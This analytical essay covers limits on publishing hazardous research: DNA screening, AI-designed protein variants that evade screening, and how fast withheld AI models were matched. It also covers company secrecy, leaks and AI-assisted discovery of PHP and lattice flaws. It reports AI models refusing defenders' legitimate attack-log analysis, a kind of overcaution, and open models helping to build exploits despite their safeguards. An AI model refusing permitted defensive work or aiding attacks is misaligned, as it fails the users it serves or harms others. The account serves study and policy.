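The policy barely restricts publication. It suggests that journals consider a stricter review for risky papers, and it may require researchers to warn a publisher before submitting one. Officials do not intend it to impede the publication of basic or applied research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). If Fouchier proposed his 2011 experiment today, the American government would almost certainly refuse to fund it. The Dutch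 government or a private foundation could still pay for it, and an American journal could still publish the results.

Purely computational research is also mostly exempt, even if it designs new forms of a germ, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The ban can apply once someone proposes to make the designed organism. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

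### Screening DNA orders

A person who designs a harmful protein on a computer must still make it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, some of which check the customer and compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. This screening can stop some people from using a method even after a journal has published it, much as the scarcity of plutonium limited the use of published bomb designs.

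Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States until recently. The 2025 order called for a revised screening framework by August of that year. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders. The requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days and apply only in the United States, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by *Science*. The policy does not cover privately funded customers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) calls on Congress to close that gap.

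Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, examines similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to screen their orders too. Suppliers that don't want American customers could ignore the rules.

### A managed-access scheme for AI-designed proteins

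AI makes this kind of screening harder. A design program can propose a protein that does the same job as a known toxin but has a different sequence, so a screening program that looks for close matches might miss it. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and several partner organisations used publicly available AI tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. They worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins.

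The screening programs missed many of the altered sequences. The team, which had begun its work in 2023, privately told screening companies and government officials about the problem and helped the companies improve their programs before it published. This followed the custom of coordinated disclosure in computer security. After the updates, the programs still missed about 3 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make those proteins, so it could not say how many would have been harmful.

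The paper explains the problem and the general approach, but leaves out the sequences and some of the code. The authors gave this material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which decides who may see it. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and experts in biosecurity review the request. The scheme sorts material into tiers by how dangerous it could be:

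- summaries that carry little risk;
- sensitive technical data;
- the working software, which is the most closely guarded.

Approved applicants sign an agreement that restricts what they may do with the material and whom they may tell. IBBIS can release material openly once it is no longer considered dangerous, and the plan provides for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided money to keep the scheme running. It says this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for a hazard of this kind.

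This is roughly the system that nobody would run for the bird-flu papers in 2012. It has a budget, a written procedure and an administrator who is neither an author nor part of a government. But it had no record of use when it was announced. To judge the scheme, outsiders would need to know how many people had applied, how many IBBIS had refused and how long the others had waited. It would also help to know if small screening companies in poorer countries had obtained the data, since attackers could benefit if those companies never made the improvements.

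Rediscovery is a greater threat to this scheme than it was to the withholding of the botulinum sequence. The Microsoft team used public design tools, so another skilled group could produce its own altered sequences without applying to IBBIS, though it would still have to find out which ones a screening company would miss. The restriction stops defenders from handing attackers finished results, but it does not keep the underlying idea secret.

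### Leaving dangerous data out of biological models

Some developers try to limit what a biological AI model can do by leaving data out of its training. EvolutionaryScale, an AI company, trained the open version of its protein model ESM3 in 2024 without sequences from viruses or from agents listed as dangerous. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released its DNA model Evo 2 with open weights in 2025. It had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, and at release Evo 2 performed poorly on those viruses, as its developers had intended.

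Filtering virus sequences out of a model's training data does not seem to give lasting protection once the weights are public. In 2025 Black and colleagues gave Evo 2 further training on virus sequences and recovered some of the missing ability, including on viruses that were not in the added data. Most of the excluded sequences are in public databases, and further training costs far less than building the original model. Filtering may still stop a casual user who lacks the skill to retrain a model, but it offers little protection against a well-equipped laboratory.

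Experiments on ordinary language models have been somewhat more encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data, and the models then resisted a good deal of later training meant to restore that knowledge. They could still use the information if it was in the prompt. Language models and DNA models learn from different material, so this result may not carry over to a model like Evo 2.

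Developers have a better chance of keeping data out of an open model if nobody has published it. Someone who wanted to add a laboratory's unpublished measurements would first have to steal them or repeat the experiments, which may take months and require equipment, live samples and trained staff.

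## How soon withheld AI models and methods were matched

Outsiders can retrain an open model such as Evo 2, but if a developer keeps a model's weights private, they first need a copy or a substitute. The table shows the lag in six well-known cases, measured from the developer's first announcement to when a comparable model became available to download.

| Withheld model | What the developer held back | Reason | First public equivalent | Lag | Country | Route |
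|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Weights of the largest version | Safety | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | United States | Students rebuilt it from the paper |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights | Commercial and safety | OPT-175B, May 2022, for approved researchers | 23 months | United States | Meta rebuilt it from the paper |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Weights and, at first, open access | Safety and commercial | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4½ months | Germany, Britain, United States | A different method, already published |
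| GPT-4, March 2023 | Weights, design and training method | Commercial and safety | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | United States | Separate development |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Code and weights | **Mainly commercial** | HelixFold3, August 2024 | Under 4 months | China | Baidu rebuilt it from the paper |
| o1, September 2024 | Weights, training method and raw reasoning | **Mainly commercial** | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | China | Separate development, possibly with some distillation |

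For AlphaFold 3 and o1, the lag mostly measures how long a trade secret lasted. A safety restriction might last longer if rivals agreed with its purpose and chose not to copy the model. Rivals had no similar reason to preserve OpenAI's competitive advantage.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version but withheld the largest one, fearing that people would use it for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest on 5 November, by Commey's count 264 days after the announcement.

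Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, put their own version of the largest GPT-2 model online on 22 August 2019, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI had described the design in a paper but had not released the training data, so the students collected similar web pages. Google gave them the cloud computing they used, worth about $50,000.

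DALL-E 2, OpenAI's program for making pictures from written descriptions, had an even shorter lead. In April 2022 OpenAI admitted only a limited number of users, partly because people might make fake pictures of real events. Stable Diffusion, a free program of the same kind, came out on 22 August. A university group in Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI built it using a method that the Munich group and Runway had published in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. They also used a public collection of image links assembled by LAION, a German non-profit. OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September. It credited better safety systems, although competition from Stable Diffusion probably contributed.

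AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. When *Nature* published the paper in May 2024, DeepMind offered a website with a daily limit on predictions and a ban on commercial use, but did not release the code. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the system to look for drugs. DeepMind had also consulted biosecurity experts, but the ban on commercial use is better explained by Isomorphic's business than by biosecurity. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

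DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024, but two companies had already released similar models. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could use freely. All three teams could work from the detailed description in DeepMind's paper.

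OpenAI revealed much less about o1. In September 2024 it announced that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train o1 to reason at length before replying. It showed that results improved with more training and more thinking time, but it didn't publish the details of its method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

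### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 but sold access through a programming interface instead of releasing the weights. OpenAI said this would pay for research and let the company cut off people who misused the model.

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, examined nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a similar design and at least 10²³ computational operations in training. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted around 30 experts, doing most of the research between April and August 2022.

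DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. Cottier judged it just close enough to GPT-3 to count as equally good, and researchers had to apply for the weights. As late as November 2022, two and a half years after the paper, he was 90 percent confident that nobody had released a clearly better model that anyone could download immediately.

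Compute was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, while Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B two years later. Better chips explain part of the difference. He ranked skill second, because a team needed people who had trained very large models. Data and ideas were smaller obstacles, because data cost much less than compute and most of the ideas were public.

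DeepMind and Google already had enough compute and skilled staff but, according to Cottier, had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models improve with size, until the GPT-3 paper showed them. He guessed that without that paper and OpenAI's earlier paper on scaling, another group would have needed about six more months to make either discovery, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months.

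Cottier also tried to measure what publication contributed. Every project he studied had published its model's design and training settings. He estimated that knowing all the settings saved a replicator about 8 percent of the computing cost. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer group attempting a replication, by about two months and Meta by only two weeks. Of the factors he examined, publicity about GPT-3 sped up the spread the most, followed by donated computing and then open-source training tools.

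Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thought the delays had probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but did not calculate by how much.

He acknowledged that many of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, and they cover one kind of model at a time when few companies could train it. He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered yet, but that changed a few months later.

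### Leaked weights and surviving copies

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied, a form of managed access that it said was meant to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the files directly with each other. By 10 March a programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

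The leak gave the public a tool that Cottier's study had found to be scarce. Meta reported that LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, despite being less than a tenth of the size. Anyone with a copy could use the model without repeating the training, which removed the main obstacle in Cottier's account. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download that July.

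Managed access failed in a similar way in January 2024, when an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that the customer had received early. In both cases, one person with permission to hold the weights could end the restriction for everyone. Laboratories that keep the weights on their own servers avoid this risk, but the weights can still be stolen.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how hard it is to withdraw a model after a lawful release. Stability AI was still holding it back in October 2022 when Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published it. Stability AI asked the hosting site Hugging Face to take it down as a leak, then dropped the complaint. As in the unilateralist's curse, the holder more willing to publish decided the outcome.

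In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the LAION image collection contained links to child sexual abuse material, and recommended that websites stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked safeguards. Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a public explanation. Other users who had kept the file soon reposted it there. New users could still get the model within minutes, and many existing programs needed only a changed link.

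### The lag in 2026

Several groups now track how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. Epoch compared models on a single index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model had not been significantly better.

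This method favors open models, because one can count as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch AI gave two other reasons its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed laboratories keep some of their best models out of public testing.

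In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. During most of 2025, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months.

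AISI used 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulations than on the short tasks, though AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. A model may also stall halfway through a simulation because it is bad at long projects in general, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

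Other groups have also compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, and its lag depends on the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government standards agency NIST, compared them on hacking and overall ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a commercial index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
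|---|---|---|
| Commercial index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking tests, NIST | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability, NIST | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated attacks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by October GLM-5.3 was the leading open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, matching the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British institute used different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened since July.

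### Substitutes for the models restricted in 2026

We cannot tell from a gap of a few months whether anyone has matched a particular restricted model. AISI warned that its figure could not be used to predict when open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed unusually large jumps in hacking ability.

Two months after the US government restricted Claude Mythos 5, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had caught up with it, if the company's own results are a fair guide. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists Z.ai's scores for CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6 percent.

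Barry's result is less favourable to Z.ai, because a lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with models from early 2026, before Anthropic had announced even Mythos Preview. The broader index is probably the better guide, since Z.ai chose which scores to publish and a difference of less than one point on a single test means little. On this evidence, nobody had publicly matched the most restricted models by October.

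GLM-5.3 was still capable enough that its developer, Z.ai, briefly restricted it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai gave selected security partners access during this period, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, while OpenAI and Anthropic have kept lasting limits on who can use their most capable hacking models. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 25 August, eleven days after the announcement. OpenAI had held back GPT-2, a far weaker model, for almost nine months.

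A model that trails the best can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Restricting Mythos 5 would do little to stop a criminal from building such attacks, even though Mythos 5 may be better at harder tasks.

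Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was another possible substitute. The British and American institutes published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. According to The Decoder, they found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks but far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

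Defenders have used these substitutes too. In July 2026 AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's computer systems. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. According to Commey, the models refused to examine the attack code, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the request as an attack. The team then finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is only one case, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused.

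ORF Middle East, a research institute, concludes from the same incident that American restrictions have moved the leading open-weight work to China instead of reducing attacks. It is doubtful that the restrictions moved this work, because Chinese companies already made the best open models in Epoch AI's data from late 2025, before the restrictions of 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That is too little time to train such a model. American restrictions may have made the Chinese models more attractive to customers without causing companies to build them.

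### What counts as a match

DeepSeek's results with R1 don't prove that it discovered OpenAI's secret method, since there may be several ways to train a model to reason. OpenAI has never published how it trained o1, so outsiders can't compare the two methods. DeepSeek rewarded its model mainly for correct final answers. It reported little success with two more complicated techniques that many outsiders had suspected OpenAI of using: grading each step of the reasoning and searching through many possible steps.

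R1 may also have benefited directly from o1 or other OpenAI models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In a peer-reviewed version of its paper that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data might have contained some. If distillation helped, R1's release date is a poor guide to how long an independent team would have needed to match o1.

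People also disagree about how similar two models must be to count as matched. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that R1 nearly caught up with OpenAI's first version of o1 after four months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a customer who needed a reliable programming assistant would date the match to 2026 rather than January 2025.

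GPT-2 had raised the same problem on a smaller scale. The programmer who rebuilt it and decided not to release his version later found that it was much weaker than OpenAI's. If he had released it, someone might have recorded a four-month lag for a model that was not equivalent.

Hardware also limits who can use a downloadable model. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run Kimi K3, so most people who can download it can't run it. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

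Published lags also leave out models and methods that nobody has matched. Suppose companies withhold ten methods. Others match six of them after eight months on average, while the remaining four are still secret after two years. A list of known matches would give an average lag of eight months, but the average for all ten is already more than fourteen months. Outsiders may not even know that the four methods exist. The table at the start of this section has this bias because it contains only models that someone matched.

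### What ended the delay

A published method made the match possible in four of the six cases. The developers of GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3 described their designs in papers, and the makers of Stable Diffusion had already published their own method. But these methods were available from the first day, so their publication can't explain why one group took four months and another took 23 months.

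The cost of computing explains more of the difference. Two students could rebuild GPT-2 with $50,000 of donated computing, while GPT-3 required millions of dollars and an experienced team. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its competitor to GPT-4, on up to 16,000 advanced chips. These costs fall quickly. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model the size of the largest GPT-2 in one day for $672. A restriction that relies on the cost of training therefore gets weaker each year, even if nobody leaks anything.

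A new training method spreads faster when rivals already have a strong model to apply it to. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a general-purpose model it had already finished. It later reported that this extra training cost about $294,000, compared with several million dollars for V3. The developer of such a cheap method can't count on computing costs to slow its rivals.

Knowing that a result was possible mattered most to companies that already had everything else they needed to reproduce it. DeepMind and Google needed to see how well GPT-3 worked, and other laboratories learned from o1 that training a model to reason was worth the effort. OpenAI could keep o1's training method secret, but it had to reveal how well the model worked because it wanted to sell it. DeepMind kept Gopher's existence quiet for a year, when it had no product to advertise.

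## How AI companies and conferences restrict publication now

DeepMind kept Gopher quiet for a year, though no law required it to. AI companies mostly decide for themselves which research to publish, and they seldom explain particular cases. A company's published policy is good evidence of what it tells its staff to do, but weaker evidence of why. Press reports contain more about motives, but they usually rely on unnamed employees who may have a grievance or know only part of the story.

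### Internal review at the large companies

At a large company, managers and lawyers normally read a paper before its authors send it to a conference, checking for trade secrets, ideas worth patenting and claims that could embarrass the company. A dispute at Google in 2020 made one such review public. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team there, had written a paper with outside academics about the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that its authors had given reviewers one day instead of two weeks.

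Gebru left Google that December. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. The paper appeared at a conference the following March, after some of the Google authors removed their names. Google had power over its employees but not over the academic co-authors. The dispute also made the paper far better known.

Google's rules became more openly commercial after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Washington Post reported that Dean told staff in February 2023 to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times described a stricter system at Google DeepMind. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper that "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and that authors often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in only four months, so a six-month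 embargo can cover most of a company's lead.

The researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that rivals could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. One said the company had also blocked a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks security papers, and the company said it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Seven people described the same embargo, which is fairly strong evidence that it exists. The evidence for the claims about particular papers is weaker, because outsiders cannot read those papers.

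Meta's main research group used to publish freely. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. That autumn the technology news site The Information reported that Meta had added another round of review before publication, and that Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, had considered resigning partly because of it.

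OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would lead the company to publish less. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's design or training, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. His statement is better evidence than most, because a senior executive speaking on the record has little reason to exaggerate his company's commercial motives.

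Anthropic has said since 2023 that it generally does not publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. This policy also keeps useful methods from its competitors. When a company has both safety and commercial reasons to withhold research, outsiders cannot tell from the withholding alone which reasons mattered. They could learn more from whether the company shares the withheld work with people who could check it for dangers but would not compete with the company.

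### Early nondisclosure policies

Two smaller organisations with much less to sell adopted secrecy. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would publish a result only if they expected publication to help make AI safer. MIRI feared that its ideas might speed up dangerous AI. It also thought its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to wonder whether each idea was safe to publish.

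At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research it had kept secret had largely fallen short of what it had hoped for. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from the public, or whether criticism from other researchers would have exposed the problems sooner.

Conjecture, a London start-up, published a policy in 2022. The policy sorts information into secret, private and public, and only people on a list may know a secret. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, was the programmer who had rebuilt GPT-2 and then withheld his version. Both policies are first-hand evidence of what the organisations intended, but they don't show how often staff followed them. They covered few people, at organisations that were not training the largest models.

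### A leak inquiry at OpenAI

Large companies now restrict information among their own employees as well. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, described the company as very secretive and said he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. OpenAI's internal chat system had several workspaces with different permissions.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of Wall Street Journal reporting, gives both sides' accounts. The Information had published a story on 1 September about a new technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the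 three had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Balesni says that he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep AI reasoning readable, and that he had removed company secrets from it. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

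None of these accounts establishes who leaked the technique. The case is better evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes protecting its model designs. The punishment may also affect people who had nothing to do with the leak. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns.

AI companies also limit what outside inspectors can see and report. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's, but told its own staff not to share model architectures with them because such details were likely to leak. OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, assess its safety systems in a pilot. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Some redaction is reasonable, since a design is easier to leak when more people know it. But an inspector who can't see or describe the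 design may have to trust the company's judgment about whether secrecy serves safety.

### What researchers can take to a new job

An employee usually remains bound by a confidentiality agreement after leaving. US trade-secret law also protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't protect a worker's general skill and experience. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can forbid a former employee to use a particular secret, but it can't keep her from taking a new job merely because of what she knows. California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements.

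Companies have the best chance in court when someone has copied files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had uploaded confidential documents about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while working with companies in China.

Holding the new employer responsible is harder. In 2025 the AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer it accused of copying files before accepting a job at OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly claimed that OpenAI itself had obtained or used xAI's secrets, but she allowed xAI to revise the complaint.

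Courts in several states have ruled that memorised information can still be a trade secret. Suppose a researcher spent a year at one laboratory on a training method that failed. At her next job, she can lawfully use the better judgement she gained from that year, but using the exact settings that finally worked, even from memory, could break the law. Her old employer would struggle to prove either that she used them or that her new team did not find them independently. If she only avoids the method that failed, she leaves almost no evidence.

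Employees who change jobs spread ideas and judgement more easily than code or weights, and mostly to other laboratories rather than the public. Employers can slow this down. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had kept some departing employees in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year, while still paying them. Strict secrecy may also encourage people to leave, as one researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was a "career killer".

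Some laws limit what a company's agreements can forbid. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, large developers cannot prevent certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law does not protect a researcher who posts a secret training method online.

### The PHP flaws

Two episodes in late 2026 tested how well companies and outside researchers could keep an AI-assisted discovery secret until its release. The first involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Its maintainers had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but thought it was too hard to exploit. Calif, a California security company, began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. According to the company's timeline in OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026), Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August and sent a working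 demonstration three days later.

Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found its first flaw on 19 August, eight days after Calif's report, and told the maintainers on 24 August. OpenAI's researchers also found the problem. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) dates their discovery to 11 August. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relies on WIRED's reporting, says only that they found it independently, after Calif did.

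Nobody had managed to exploit the weakness in two years, and then at least two teams, Calif and Wiz, did so within weeks. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol. Shared tools may make such coincidences common, but one case is not enough to estimate how often rediscovery happens in general.

All the teams reported privately, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections. The maintainers planned to release the repair on 22 October but moved it forward a day after someone disclosed the flaws early. The flaws had stayed secret for 71 days after Calif's first report. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) claims that AI has made the customary 90-day wait pointless. The PHP case doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the maintainers needed most of that time and had only one full-time employee.

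Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon detected attempted attacks before the announcement and did not know how the attackers had learned of the flaws. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, which the early disclosure might explain. It counted tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes afterwards and later millions. Three days after the release, the PHP Foundation said it knew of no successful attack.

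Many users could not benefit from the delay. According to Tom's Hardware, 73 percent of PHP installations run unsupported versions, which received no official fix. Their owners had to upgrade, rely on outside filters or accept the risk.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

The second episode concerned encryption. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and other common encryption methods, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" encryption. Much of it relies on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Someone who could solve certain problems about these grids could break the encryption. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST adopted two lattice-based standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

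Anthropic had already published some attacks found with AI. Its July 2026 post, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

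On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent new results on lattices to several cryptographers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It also sent drafts to the US government. Reviewers had two weeks before publication, much less than the 90 days common for software flaws. There was no flaw in working systems to repair, so the reviewers mainly had to check the mathematics and prepare advice.

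### Two weeks of rumours

The reviewers kept the method secret, but news that something was coming got out. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on 24 November that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. The next day he wrote that he was virtually certain that AI laboratories had results that would break some current encryption. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), he also warned that he did not know the details and that the stories might have changed in the retelling. Readers on social media paid less attention to these warnings. On 27 November he wrote that a major theoretical result would soon appear and would not endanger systems in use.

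Two days later Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers that advises on how to disclose a broken cipher. The group did not explain on its site why it had just formed. People took the link as a sign of a disaster, although Weis said the group was independent and he was not announcing anything.

On 30 November, Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. This was a version of a method the Partnership on AI had suggested for claiming credit without revealing a result. Nobody can run a hash backwards, but anyone can guess the original text, hash the guess and check whether the hashes match. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that another user had two AI models generate plausible titles until one matched. The method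 would still have been safe if Hoskinson had hashed the whole paper, because its text would have been practically impossible to guess. A technical title is easier to guess because it has only a few words in a predictable order.

Three reviewers also described the findings to NPR before Anthropic released them that night. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says that they asked for anonymity because the findings were not yet public, and discloses that Anthropic gives NPR money. The reviewers mainly said that the attack was impractical, so the leak probably reduced the panic.

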